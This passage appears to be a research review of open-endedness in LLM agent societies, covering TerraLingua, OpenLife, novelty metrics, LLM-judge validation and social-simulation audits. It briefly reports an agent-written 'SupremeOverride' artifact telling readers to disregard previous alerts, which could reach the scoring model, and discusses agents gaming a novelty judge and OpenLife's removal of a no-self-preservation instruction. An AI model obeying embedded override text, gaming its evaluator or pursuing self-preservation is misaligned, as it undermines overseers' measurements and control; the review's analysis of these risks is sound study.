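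Soros and Stanley tested only the second condition. In their simulated world, Chromaria, colourful creatures search for a place to plant themselves and can reproduce only if the colours there match their own. A planted creature stays in place permanently, so its body becomes a new spot where others might match. In the control version, creatures couldn't sense one another, which left only the original coloured border and white background to match. After 50,000 reproductions, the creatures' paths varied much more in the standard version. The average variance in position was 1,273 in the standard version against 380 in the control in one world, and 1,579 against 625 in another, with five runs of each version per world.

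One simulated world is too little evidence for Soros and Stanley's conclusion that the condition is necessary. The manipulation also partly produces the measured result, since creatures that can plant only at the border will tend to take similar paths. Soros and Stanley leave open whether the four conditions together are sufficient.

*TerraLingua* claims to mirror all four conditions. It clearly meets the third, because each agent chooses its own actions, and it meets the first as long as gathering energy and staying alive count as non-trivial. The second is more doubtful, because agents get energy only from food or each other, and no artifact can add another source. One agent wrote an "Energy Sharing Hub" that was supposed to transfer ten units when a reader activated it, but artifacts are only text, so activating it does nothing. TerraLingua's agents could invent the village's booking rule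 but not the program that grabs bookings. A clever artifact may still help someone find food or persuade a neighbour to share, so the second condition holds for strategies, though not for resources.

Whether the fourth condition holds depends on what we count as an individual. An agent consists of eight bounded numbers, a short note and a few possessions, so it can't grow much. The collection of artifacts can keep growing, and most of the interesting change happens there.

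INERT resembles Soros and Stanley's control, since both prevent individuals from perceiving what earlier ones left behind. Less accumulated in both cases. The longer survival in INERT is consistent with the conditions, which concern continued novelty, because a society can survive for a long time while repeating itself.

### Agents with an archive but no hunger

Other experiments keep the memory and the artifacts but remove death and scarcity. The simplest, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), gave a single agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small model, a file for long-term memory, the ability to read and write other files, and an instruction to set its own tasks. The agent chose to build a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for perfect or square numbers. These are standard exercises in the text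 that such models are trained on.

The agent also repeated tasks. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, or it saved the result without the task, and on the next run it proposed the same task again. It proposed the most varied tasks when told to store the task, the action and the outcome together. When a person asked for more novelty, the agent adjusted on the next run, but it never saved the request, so the effect soon disappeared. This was a small qualitative study of one weak model, so it is weak evidence about stronger agents. Still, the agent's later behavior depended heavily on what it chose to write down, because it lost everything else when the run ended.

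*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found a similar narrowness at a higher level. Agents with persistent memory and no task settled into one of three patterns: building projects, investigating their own workings, or philosophising. The study attributes these patterns to training data and architecture rather than to self-awareness.

Societies of agents can be compared with the people who used Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 to about 2016. Each picture came from a small neural network that turned a pixel's position into a colour. Visitors chose a picture, the site showed them mutated versions, and they selected parents for the next round until they had something worth publishing. Other visitors could then breed new pictures from the published one. Open-endedness researchers often cite Picbreeder as a case where people kept finding new things without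 a common goal.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In each session, the model looked at 100 images from the archive, picked one or started afresh, chose among 15 candidates for 20 generations, and published one with a title. The researchers imposed the 20 generations because the models otherwise published quickly and stopped. They ran 2,000 sessions per archive and repeated each setting six times. Coverage measures how widely the images in the final archive spread out, judged by appearance or by the meaning of captions:

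| Who made the choices | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Gemini, run with its default settings, produced an archive hardly more varied than one made by random choices. It contained more recognisable objects than the random archive, and almost as many as the human archive by the researchers' measure. But it had dozens of near-copies of the same fox-like and fishbone-like shapes, because the model kept choosing the same few images as parents.

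Assigning a random personality to each session, drawn from a pool of 1,000, raised semantic coverage slightly above the human level. However, between 10% and 20% of the images in the archives with many personalities were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. A captioning model can describe such patterns in many different ways, so they may account for part of the improvement. A pool of only ten personalities didn't improve visual coverage. One of the ten included instructions to search for the colour of terracotta, and the sessions that used it filled part of the archive with nearly identical reddish squares.

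Memory had an uneven effect here too. Visual coverage was 0.527 when the model saw only the current turn and 0.614 when it also saw the previous one. With ten earlier turns it fell to 0.512, and several archives filled up with soda cans seen from above. It recovered to 0.595 with the full history of the session, but Earle and colleagues had also added an instruction to explain what was new about each publication. Like LONG MEMORY, these results suggest that giving an agent more history can hurt. The newer Gemini 3 Pro produced worse archives than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers describe it as more prone to perfectionist fixations.

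### Agents on the open internet

One response to a closed world that stops producing surprises is to connect its agents to the outside world. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) put six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks, with a chat server, websites, social media accounts and a way to receive payments. Each agent runs on a schedule, reads files that describe who it is and how it should act, and can rewrite those files for its next run. Every call to the model costs money, and an agent whose budget runs out counts as dead.

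The agents did produce a lot. One composed over a thousand pieces of music. After an agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace, the others received a warning. The group also built a system in which agents sign a digital fingerprint of each other's memories to vouch that a peer is the same continuing agent and not a person typing.

But differential survival didn't change the agents' behaviour, because the selection pressure never really worked. The agents had no offspring. They started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. The only earnings that Masumori and colleagues report came on day 85, when a stranger bought a book of one agent's essays for $5.

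The researchers caused some of the change themselves. In late April they deleted an instruction that told agents to have no independent goals and not to seek self-preservation, and they told the agents that they were artificial life. Self-initiated messages then climbed steeply. Throughout the run, the researchers also repaired things that broke and added new components, often at the agents' request. They argue that self-maintenance can be studied only in a system that is free to change, which is fair, but as they acknowledge, this makes it impossible to say which change had which effect. The agents' self-directed writing became easier to tell apart during April, and the differences peaked in mid-May, then levelled off but persisted.

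TerraLingua opened to the public in the summer of 2026, and Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes what happened. One line of agents wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations. Another, which the company traced through 117 generations, set breeding quotas and later wrote manifestos against them. Cognizant also planted a joke scripture about search-engine rankings. Eight agents read the original, and their successors expanded its six rules to more than 2,550. A rival faction then destroyed 98.6% of the accumulated text.

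Cognizant chose these highlights from a run without a control group. It says that nobody designed the behaviours, but people had some influence on them, most obviously by planting the scripture. Agents' names may also have influenced them. An agent called bad_troll robbed a newborn and boasted about it, and in the research version of TerraLingua an agent's prompt begins with its name. The poems and the scripture do show text outlasting its authors and shaping what later agents wrote. It is unclear whether the six-thousandth poem offered a reader anything that the first thousand didn't.

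### Unbounded novelty or a long transient

No finite run can prove that novelty will never end, because the formal definition covers every future time, but a run that ends in extinction disproves it. TerraLingua's research runs stopped before step 3,000 only if the population died out, so any condition whose runs averaged fewer than 3,000 steps must include at least one extinction. All six conditions in the table above, even INERT, have averages below 3,000.

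The runs that lasted show only modest signs of continuing novelty. The LLM judge gave most artifacts a novelty score of zero, and in CORE only about one in 250 scored above 3 out of 5. Most of what people write is unoriginal too, so a low share is not strong evidence against continuing novelty. Continuing novelty requires that the rare new artifacts keep appearing late in a run, and an average over the whole run can't show whether they do. In the conditions that allowed reuse, the complexity of the texts either kept growing or levelled off, and levelling off would match the familiar pattern from Tierra and Avida.

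Frozen weights do limit how many different artifacts a society can produce, but the limit is very high. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible artifacts of 500 tokens. The practical limit is lower because the model has a real chance of writing only a small fraction of these. The calculators and the soda cans suggest that this range can be narrow unless the prompt contains something unusual.

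Human culture has changed enormously in a few thousand years while human genes have changed little. This gives some reason for optimism about agents with fixed weights, but people's brains change as they learn, and a child can spend twenty years absorbing what earlier generations wrote. An agent in TerraLingua starts every step with the same weights and 250 tokens of notes. Its society can accumulate a library, but each agent can read only a small part of it at a time.

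For now, the change in these societies is better described as a long transient. CORE may be open-ended over one or two thousand steps, much as AdA was over about a month of training. The public run and OpenLife could go on for longer, but people keep adding to both, so some of any further novelty will come from outside.

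## Measuring whether a society still produces anything new

Distinguishing a long transient from continuing novelty requires measuring how much novelty a society still produces late in a run. A metric needs dimensions fixed in advance, such as a list of behaviours to count, but an open-ended society produces novelty along dimensions nobody listed. For example, a count of the village's original jobs would miss a new one like the booking officer. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) quotes a similar complaint that in artificial life research, the concepts, working definitions and measurements of open-endedness don't match.

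Complete logs partly make up for categories the designers failed to anticipate. When someone notices a new role, such as booking officer, the designers can add a category for it and recount from the earlier logs. But anyone who tries enough categories will find one whose count keeps rising, even in a stagnant society. Researchers therefore need to test a category they found in one run on another run.

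### The metrics of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues propose metrics under five headings. Each one depends on something that a person has to define first:

| Heading | Proposed metrics | What someone has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | unique states or items found, coverage of the environment's features, Shannon entropy | the states, items and features |
| Adaptation | improvement in task success, how often strategies change when the environment shifts | the tasks and strategies |
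| Innovation | rate of novel behaviours, diversity of norms or artifacts | when two behaviours count as different |
| Stability and alignment | resilience to disturbances, agreement with externally defined norms | the normal state and the norms |
| Memory | consistency over time, accuracy over many rounds | what an accurate memory would contain |

The paper gives a formula only for entropy and tests none of the metrics in the table. It also says agents should be judged on their capacity to "outgrow task definitions", but none of the metrics measure this.

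Coverage, the share of available features that agents use, is a reasonable metric, but it can miss or penalize new construction. Suppose a village starts with 20 features and its agents use all of them, so coverage is 100%. The agents then build ten more and have so far used five of them. If the designers keep the original list, coverage stays at 100% and doesn't reflect the new features. If they update the list, the additions lower coverage to 25 out of 30, or 83%, even though they make the village richer.

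Shannon entropy measures how evenly a population spreads over a set of categories. If p(x) is the share of behaviour x, then

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If four behaviours are equally common, each has a share of 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the village replaces all four with new behaviours that are also equally common, the entropy is still 2 bits. If eight agents instead each post a different random string, it rises to 3 bits. Entropy therefore can't detect a complete change of culture, and it gives gibberish a higher score.

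Entropy also depends on how the researcher labels behaviours. Splitting each of the four behaviours into equally common morning and evening versions raises the same village's entropy from 2 bits to 3. Entropy is still useful for detecting a monoculture, since it drops to zero when everyone does the same thing, but it measures variety at one moment and not change over time.

One fix is to penalise randomness. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), which studies small neural networks that compete for space on a grid, multiplies the grid's normalised entropy by one minus its compressibility ratio. A uniform grid scores zero because it has no entropy. Random noise scores close to zero because it hardly compresses, so the ratio is near one. Patterns with some structure score higher. The paper also measures the share of time in which several competitors coexist, which stays at about 100% through 500 rounds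 of training. It concludes that competition drives the population towards a stable attractor between order and chaos. These results are good evidence of coexistence, but a system can stay at a stable attractor without producing anything new. Swapping every pattern for another of equal complexity would leave both scores unchanged.

Another fix is to compare this month's behaviours with last month's. This counts the four replacements as new, but if the village later returns to the original four, it counts those as new again. The measure therefore has to compare behaviours with everything the society has ever done, and it still needs a way to exclude the random strings.

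### What artificial life researchers count

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) credits Bedau and Packard with the measures of evolutionary activity that later work builds on. These measures count a component's use, so a component such as a species accumulates activity for as long as it persists. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a calculation that starts with a species' population at each moment, subtracts the part that would have arisen without adaptation, sums the remainder over the species' lifetime, and averages over all species. A separate statistic measures new activity.

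A neutral shadow model provides the amount to subtract. It is a second simulation identical to the first except that natural selection is turned off, so species spread or disappear only by luck. If a species does no better in the real run than species in the shadow run, its success isn't evidence of adaptation. Bedau used the statistics to sort systems into four classes, and none of the artificial life models he tested, including Tierra, reached the fourth.

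To apply this to the village, researchers would have to decide when two texts are the same component. Requiring identical wording would make every edit of the booking rule a new component, while grouping texts by idea would require someone to judge whether they express the same one. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as use. For TerraLingua, counting how often agents read a text or act on it would be better than counting its mere existence, because a permanent note that nobody reads would otherwise gain activity forever.

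A neutral shadow of the village could keep the same number of notices and daily readings, but choose at random which notice an agent reads. If agents read the booking rule 40 times a day for a month and a typical shadow notice gets ten readings a day, the rule has an excess of 30 a day. TerraLingua's INERT condition can't serve as the shadow because it stops agents from reading any artifacts, which changes how they spend their time as well as which texts spread.

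Comparing a system with even a good shadow can fail to detect open-endedness. Packard and colleagues point out that open-endedness can occur in artificial systems that seem free from adaptation and selection. In such a system, the shadow would be as active as the original, so the excess activity would be near zero no matter how many new things appeared.

Dolson and colleagues' MODES toolbox, from 2019, starts with a persistence filter. At each census it keeps only the types that still have descendants a set interval later, which removes most random mutants. It then takes four measurements of what remains:

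- *change*, the number of types that were absent from the previous census;
- *novelty*, the number of types absent from every earlier census;
- *complexity*, the amount of functional information in the most complex type;
- *ecology*, the entropy of the surviving types.

This approach handles all the examples where entropy failed. If four new behaviours appear and last, the village scores 4 on change and 4 on novelty. If it returns to its old behaviours, it scores 4 on change but 0 on novelty. Random strings score 0 as long as no agent builds on them.

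MODES has no shadow model, so the filter has to serve as the baseline. It excludes types that die out quickly, but a type can also pass by luck. For a text-based society, researchers would need a record of which text descends from which, and a filter interval longer than an agent's life, so that a text counts only if later generations keep using it. Complexity is harder to measure in such a society. In Avida, where the organisms are small programs, a researcher can remove one instruction at a time and see whether the organism does worse. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) objects that some of the toolbox's metrics make sense only in Avida. Researchers could delete each sentence of the booking rule in turn and rerun the village, but they would need many runs per deletion to separate its effect from chance.

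*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that these three properties were only loosely coupled in its simulated organisms. This is a reason to measure complexity directly instead of inferring it from novelty, even though direct measurement takes more resources.

The third approach counts problems that a system both invents and solves. Enhanced POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, generates obstacle courses alongside agents that learn to cross them. Its metric is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counts only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced up to that point, and if some agent later solves it. The total can't fall, so the test is whether it keeps rising. Wang and colleagues reported that the original POET's count levelled off while the enhanced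 version's continued to climb.

ANNECS has no shadow model either. Its admission rule excludes trivial and impossible courses, which make up most of what a random generator would contribute. Enhanced POET measures a course's novelty by having many agents attempt it and ranking them. Two courses that rank the agents in the same order count as alike, even if they look different.

This is a promising idea for societies, because nobody has to list the features of a rule in advance. If the café switches from first come, first served to bookings, the tables go to organised agents instead of fast ones, so the ranking changes and the booking rule counts as new. A politer version of the same rule doesn't count, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. However, the method needs a score for how well each agent is doing, and the village has none, though TerraLingua could use energy or offspring. It is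 also unclear what it means to solve a rule, since an agent can obey it, evade it or get it abolished. And the thousands of poems in TerraLingua's public run might never change anyone's ranking, in which case ANNECS would count none of them as new.

### Measuring prediction directly

The formal definition of open-endedness suggests a measure that needs no categories of behaviour. One predictor is given the society's first 500 artifacts and another the first 1,000, and both are tested on artifacts from later in the run. If the first predictor's loss is higher on later artifacts, the society is still producing novelty for that predictor. If the second predictor has a lower loss than the first on the same artifacts, the novelty is learnable. Replacing all four behaviours would raise the loss of a predictor that had seen only the old ones. Random strings would also give a high loss, but seeing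 more of them would hardly lower it.

TerraLingua measures something close to this, but with a predictor that never learns from the society's earlier artifacts. One part of its complexity score is surprisal, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that GPT-2, an old language model, gives to each token. This shows how unusual a text is compared with GPT-2's training data, so a text can score high even if the society has already produced a hundred like it. One manifesto in the CORE condition contained a Chinese phrase meaning "free from the constraints of orders and commands". A predictor trained mostly on English would give the phrase a very high surprisal, although the manifesto expressed much the same idea in English.

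Two other parts of the score have a similar weakness. The size of the text after compression rises with length and randomness. The average rarity of the words is also easy to raise, because a word missing from the reference corpus is treated as being as rare as the rarest word in it. A random string would therefore do well on three of the four parts, and only the measure of grammatical depth might give it a low score. TerraLingua's agents mostly wrote ordinary sentences, so this probably had little effect on the comparison between conditions, but agents could easily exploit the score if they were rewarded for it.

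### Asking a language model what is interesting

A society can be unpredictable and learnable in ways that nobody cares about. For example, the village could introduce a new colour of napkin every day, in a sequence that takes weeks to learn. In 2023, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues addressed this problem with OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness), which chooses an agent's training tasks from a huge set. A filter for learning progress removes tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it can leave endless small variations of one task. OMNI therefore also uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues argue that a model trained on human writing has absorbed much of what people consider interesting, although nobody can write it down as a formula. In their experiments, agents trained with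 OMNI outperformed agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

That is evidence that the judgements were useful for training, but weaker evidence that they would measure a society well. Training can tolerate many bad judgements as long as the good ones help, whereas measuring whether novelty is declining requires a judge whose errors don't change over the run.

### The AI Anthropologist, step by step

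TerraLingua's AI Anthropologist is an LLM judge that analyses a society's logs after a run ends. The researchers derived its protocol from exploratory runs and then kept it unchanged. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyses agents and groups and scores novelty, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 classifies artifacts and reconstructs their ancestry. The agents run on a DeepSeek model, so the judge isn't scoring its own model's output.

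The analysis of individual agents has two passes. In the annotation pass, Sonnet reads an agent's whole life log and assigns tags. Eight tags cover single events, such as "deception" and "territory claim", and twelve cover longer behaviours, such as foraging and reciprocity. Sonnet gives each tag a time, a confidence from 0 to 10 and an exact quotation from the log. The quotations are a good safeguard because an ordinary program can check that they appear in the log. Sonnet can also use an "unexpected" tag, with a free-text description, for patterns that fit no other tag.

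In the audit pass, Sonnet gets the log again with the annotations and marks each annotation as pass, fail or revise. The prompt tells it to verify the annotations rather than start afresh. The audit can therefore remove a deception that was wrongly annotated, but it cannot add one that the first pass missed. Because the same model does both passes, the audit may also repeat a misunderstanding from the first.

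The next step is to find communities. A program links agents according to their interactions over the entire run, with fixed weights:

| Interaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| seeing one another | 0.1 |
| message | 0.5 |
| gift of energy | 1 |
| theft of energy | −1 |
| exchange of an artifact | 5 |
| parent and child | 10 |

An algorithm then spreads labels between linked agents until each community shares a label. An agent can belong to several communities. The algorithm can't handle negative weights, so the program uses their absolute values. As a result, a thief and its victim count as connected. Sonnet then reads each community's combined logs and tags group phenomena such as voting, punishment and division of labour, again with an audit.

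A birth carries as much weight as 20 messages or 100 sightings, so communities may largely follow families. Because the links cover the whole run, members of a community may never have been alive at the same time, and a group that splits halfway through can still appear as one. An average artifact reached 41% of the agents in its own community but only 6% of outsiders, which the researchers present as a sign of shared group memory. Part of this gap follows from the method, because agents have to be in an artifact's cell or carry it to read it, and the program groups agents that meet often and exchange artifacts. A neutral baseline with the same movements but shuffled reading would show how much of the gap is left after accounting for this.

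The judge's free-text summaries can describe behaviour that isn't on a predefined list. In one community, agents wrote exploration guidelines, a strategy guide and an offer of collaboration, and linked them to one another. The Anthropologist described the result as resembling "academic publication and citation". That description is more informative than a count of tags, but it also shows how readily the model compares what agents do to a familiar human institution.

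To score novelty, Sonnet receives every earlier artifact with its score, plus the artifacts from the current step. It scores each new artifact from 0, for a theme or purpose that already exists, to 5, for a completely new direction. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore changes of wording. Sonnet scores every artifact five times, and the program averages the results to reduce random error. If the errors are independent and single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all five scores share, and an early misjudgement can influence every later score because all five prompts contain the same earlier scores.

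To reconstruct lineages, Haiku looks at what the author of an artifact saw, remembered and reasoned when creating it, along with a list of candidate ancestors. It assigns each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1, and the analysis of lineage depth keeps only links of at least 0.7. Ancestors include texts that merely inspired the author, and inspiration is hard to verify. One could estimate the error rate by adding decoys from a different run to the candidates, since any link to a decoy must be wrong.

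Haiku also sorts artifacts into information, coordination, institutions and governance. Artifacts that fit more than one category are assigned to the more complex one. A note that gives the location of food and proposes a rule for sharing it therefore counts as governance, which makes the society look slightly more advanced than if such notes were assigned to the simpler category.

### What the novelty scores show

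These are the shares of artifacts with novelty scores above 3 that the researchers report, next to how long the societies survived:

| Condition | Above 3, up to 4.2 | Above 4.2 | Survival (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.19% | 0.21% | 1,671 |
| CREATIVE | 0.21% | 0.19% | 108 |
| ABUNDANCE | 0.53% | 1.06% | 419 |
| ARTIFACT COST | 0.78% | 0.98% | not stated |
| INERT | not stated | 0.12% | 2,251 |

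The share of highly novel artifacts was five times as high in ABUNDANCE as in CORE, but ABUNDANCE's artifacts were less complex and their lineages shallower. The paper concludes that the extra novelty came from noisier generation, and that a claim of open-endedness also requires persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity. Requiring all of these together is sensible, and it fits the finding that such measures are only loosely related in digital organisms.

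A simpler explanation for the high share, though, is that the judge compares each artifact with everything before it, which makes novelty easy to achieve at the start. The note "Hello, I'm alive!" scored a perfect 5 at step 0, when there was nothing to compare it with. The judge also doesn't compare artifacts from the same step with one another, so two agents that have the same idea at once can both get full credit. Suppose a society produces ten highly novel artifacts among its first 1,000 and two in every later 1,000. Its share is 1% if it dies after 1,000 artifacts, but only 0.36% (18 out of 5,000) if it goes on to 5,000, even though it has then produced more of them.

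The short-lived ABUNDANCE societies and the long-lived INERT societies fit this pattern, but CREATIVE doesn't. It had the shortest life of all and a share close to CORE's, so length can't explain everything. The standard way to compare samples of different sizes in ecology is to cut them all to the size of the smallest, which here would mean comparing the first few hundred artifacts of every run. Showing whether novelty continues would also require plotting the number of high-scoring artifacts per 1,000 over each run.

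A falling curve would still need careful interpretation, because the score depends on the society's existing repertoire. The same farewell note scores 4.2 in a society that has never seen one and close to zero in a society full of them. That is correct for measuring novelty within one society, but an average of 1 is a different achievement in a young society than in an old one. The score also ignores what exists outside the society, so a leap-year checker would count as highly novel in a society without one, however many there are on the internet.

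The judge's task also gets harder over the run, because it compares a new artifact with only a handful of others at step 10 but may have to search through thousands at step 2,000. If it overlooks old matches, late artifacts will look more novel than they are, and a stagnant society will seem inventive. To detect this error, one could give the judge two kinds of control text at regular intervals: a paraphrase of an old artifact, which should score 0, and a text on a subject the society has never touched, which should score high. If the scores for the controls drift, the scores for the society's own artifacts probably do too. The agents would never see the controls, so the test wouldn't disturb the society.

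### Does the judge agree with people?

TerraLingua reports evaluating the AI Anthropologist by comparing its analyses with human assessments, but the paper's results and appendices don't give an agreement figure, the number of human raters or the items they rated. The paper acknowledges that the AI Anthropologist can misclassify events. Its novelty scores and lineages therefore have no published error rate, and comparing conditions requires assuming that it makes similar errors in all of them.

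The closest outside evidence is discouraging. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could identify 121 features of rituals in 567 excerpts from descriptions of human cultures. The models performed well below the level needed for reliable automatic annotation, and had particular trouble with longer texts, ambiguous concepts and features that call for a ranking. The Anthropologist's work involves all three, since it reads records of whole lives, looks for "cultural norms" and scores novelty on a ranked scale. However, the study didn't test the Anthropologist, and agents' logs are more uniform than ethnographies and record actions explicitly.

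Goodall and colleagues also found that the models struggled with the features on which human coders disagreed, so agreement between humans roughly limited how well the models could do. A validation of the Anthropologist should therefore report how well the human raters agree with each other. If two people can't agree whether a manifesto is a new idea, a low score for the model reflects the vagueness of the concept more than a fault in the model.

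Raw agreement would be misleading here because high scores are so rare. In CORE, only 0.4% of artifacts scored above 3. Imagine a lazy judge that labels everything unoriginal, and a human rater who flags 0.4% of the artifacts. They agree on 99.6% of them. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the lazy judge, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 99.6%, so κ is zero. A useful validation would oversample high-scoring artifacts, include artifacts from both early and late in the run, and hide the model's scores from the human raters.

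### Keeping the judge out of the world

The Anthropologist works only after the run, and TerraLingua's agents can't see its scores, so they can't adapt to them. If TerraLingua rewarded its agents for novelty, they could gain more by posting nonsense that the judge scores highly than by inventing a useful rule, and the score would stop measuring what the designers wanted. OMNI lacks this protection because its judgements decide what the agents train on next. This influence also makes OMNI useful for steering a system, which the Anthropologist can't do.

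Separation doesn't prevent accidental errors, such as the noisy images that probably raised the variety scores in Earle and colleagues' picture archives. Text adds another problem because the artifacts become part of the judge's prompt. One TerraLingua agent wrote an artifact called "SupremeOverride" that began with an emergency override and told readers to disregard all previous alerts. The agent meant it for its neighbours, but a language model scoring the text reads the same instruction.

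Scores can also influence the society through researchers' choices. If researchers try ten versions of a prompt and publish the one that scores highest for novelty, they have optimised for the judge even though the agents haven't. A second judge, used only once at the end, would help to reveal this.

Public access makes the separation harder to maintain. Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) invites anyone to add an agent to the world, and the Anthropologist's scoring prompt is in the published paper, so an outsider could write an agent to produce what the prompt rewards. The developers also influence the public world. Cognizant planted a joke scripture in it, and the judge would credit the society with inventing that scripture unless its origin were labeled. A measure of the society's own novelty therefore has to record which artifacts came from outside and track what the agents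 derive from them.

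## Checking that observed social behaviour is real

An accurate record of what a society did may not show why it happened. Suppose the village's logs show that the agents created the job of booking officer. The job may have emerged from their dealings with one another, which is what an observer hopes to find. But the prompt may have steered them towards it, or the model may have matched the setup to a well-known experiment and produced the expected result. The job may also be a fluke that wouldn't appear in the next ten runs.

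Published work has rarely ruled these explanations out. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that simulate human societies with LLM agents. In 15 of them, the only evidence that the simulation resembled reality was subjective, such as a judgement that the agents seemed believable. Most relied on a single run, and none did the sensitivity analysis needed to find out which settings the result depended on.

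Some papers compared agents with data about people, but often on the wrong features. For example, researchers testing a ranking algorithm on a simulated social network might check whether the posts read like human posts. But the algorithm's effect depends on when and how users react to one another, so human-like posts are little evidence that the simulation gets that effect right.

Some older simulations were useful without being realistic. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation resembles no actual city, but its agents follow rules so simple that a reader can see how they produce segregation. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that LLM agents can offer either simplicity or realism, because it is hard to trace how an LLM reaches a decision and nobody has yet shown that its decisions match people's.

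### The audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, covers far more of the field. Its researchers searched four databases for papers published between December 2022 and May 2026, and found 576 simulations in 350 papers. They registered their plan beforehand and disclosed five later changes. Language models did the screening, and their majority vote agreed with two human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled records. The researchers then checked each simulation against six principles, whose initials give the paper its name:

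| Principle | What the researchers looked for | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | one agent's output affects another agent | 92.6% |
| Memory | agents keep information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | instructions don't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | models can't work out what the study is testing | 37.7% |
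| Realism | the study compares its results with data about people | 36.1% |

The percentages leave out simulations whose papers disclosed too little to judge. Only 14 of the 576 met all six principles.

The audit also found that models recognised a study's purpose in an average of 65.2% of cases, a figure that is easy to misread. Each case is one model reading one study's instructions. The researchers gave the instructions to six recent models and asked each to infer the study's topic and expected findings. Three models then marked the answers. Individual models' recognition rates ranged from 60% to 72%.

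This measures whether a model can guess the purpose when asked. It doesn't show that the agents in the original run guessed it, or that they acted differently as a result. The possibility still deserves attention because people do react this way. The paper cites a 1959 experiment by Orne in which the effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. It also concludes that the problem grows as models improve, since older models scored 50.8% in a pilot. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the difference could come from the papers instead of the models.

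The other figure is 50.6%, which the abstract describes as the share of prompts with constraints that predetermined the outcome. This is an average of six models' judgements about whether each study's instructions contained unnecessary steering. Nobody reran all the simulations without the constraints to check. The models disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27%. On 33 simulations that people had also judged, the models' agreement with the human judges averaged a kappa of 0.49. The models tended to flag personality traits that the human judges considered legitimate, so the true share may well be lower.

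Only ten of the simulations were open-ended agent societies. Seven of the eight with usable instructions passed the unawareness test, which makes sense because a model has little to guess when the simulation has no set hypothesis. But only three of the eight passed the test for steering, and none that the researchers could judge on realism compared its results with data about people.

### Five reruns

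The researchers also reran five experiments with public code, after removing the flaws they had found:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | deleted an instruction to show confirmation bias | agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friendships among three agents | hid who liked whom, so agents had to infer it from conversation | balanced trios fell from 61% to 34% |
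| Telephone game | deleted an instruction to be "as accurate as possible" | the message lost its meaning faster |
| Herd behaviour | replaced a count of other agents' answers with a conversation | agents switched to the group's answer less often |
| Growth of a social network | replaced friend counts with conversations | no detectable change |

The fake-news result is the most convincing because the researchers changed only one instruction. The gap persisted when they reworded the prompts, although it shrank from 23 percentage points to 16. They treated the 18 runs of each version as independent, but those runs covered only six news stories, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

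The friendship experiment is harder to interpret. A trio is balanced if, for example, two friends share an enemy. The researchers attribute most of the drop to agents no longer recognising the theory behind the experiment, and report that agents in the original version often cited it in their reasoning. But the new version also withheld information, and an agent can't side with its friend against a common enemy if it doesn't know who the enemy is. This missing information could explain some or all of the drop.

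The abstract's claim that collective effects "often vanish or reverse" is stronger than these averages support. Four effects weakened and one stayed the same. The reruns also covered only experiments that broke at least one principle, and used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They therefore show that such flaws can produce a collective effect, but not how many of the 576 simulations would fail a similar check.

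### Behaviour recalled from training data

Hiding a study's purpose doesn't help if the model's training data describes similar experiments and the model reproduces their outcome. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), the journal version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, lists this as an obstacle to validation. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise it against an experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues. Agents met in random pairs and each chose a word. They were rewarded if the words matched and penalised if they didn't. The population settled on one word, but this "naming game" is a standard model in the research literature, so the agents may have reproduced a result from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that agents kept only the last word that had matched,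 which mechanically favours agreement.

The original team's response, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), accepts that leakage may spoil some experiments but maintains that populations of models can still have dynamics of their own. One way to look for these dynamics is to compare the words that identical populations settle on in different runs. A model that has read about the naming game may know that players end up agreeing, but that doesn't determine which word a particular population will choose. If the word differs between runs, something that happened during the runs must have caused the difference.

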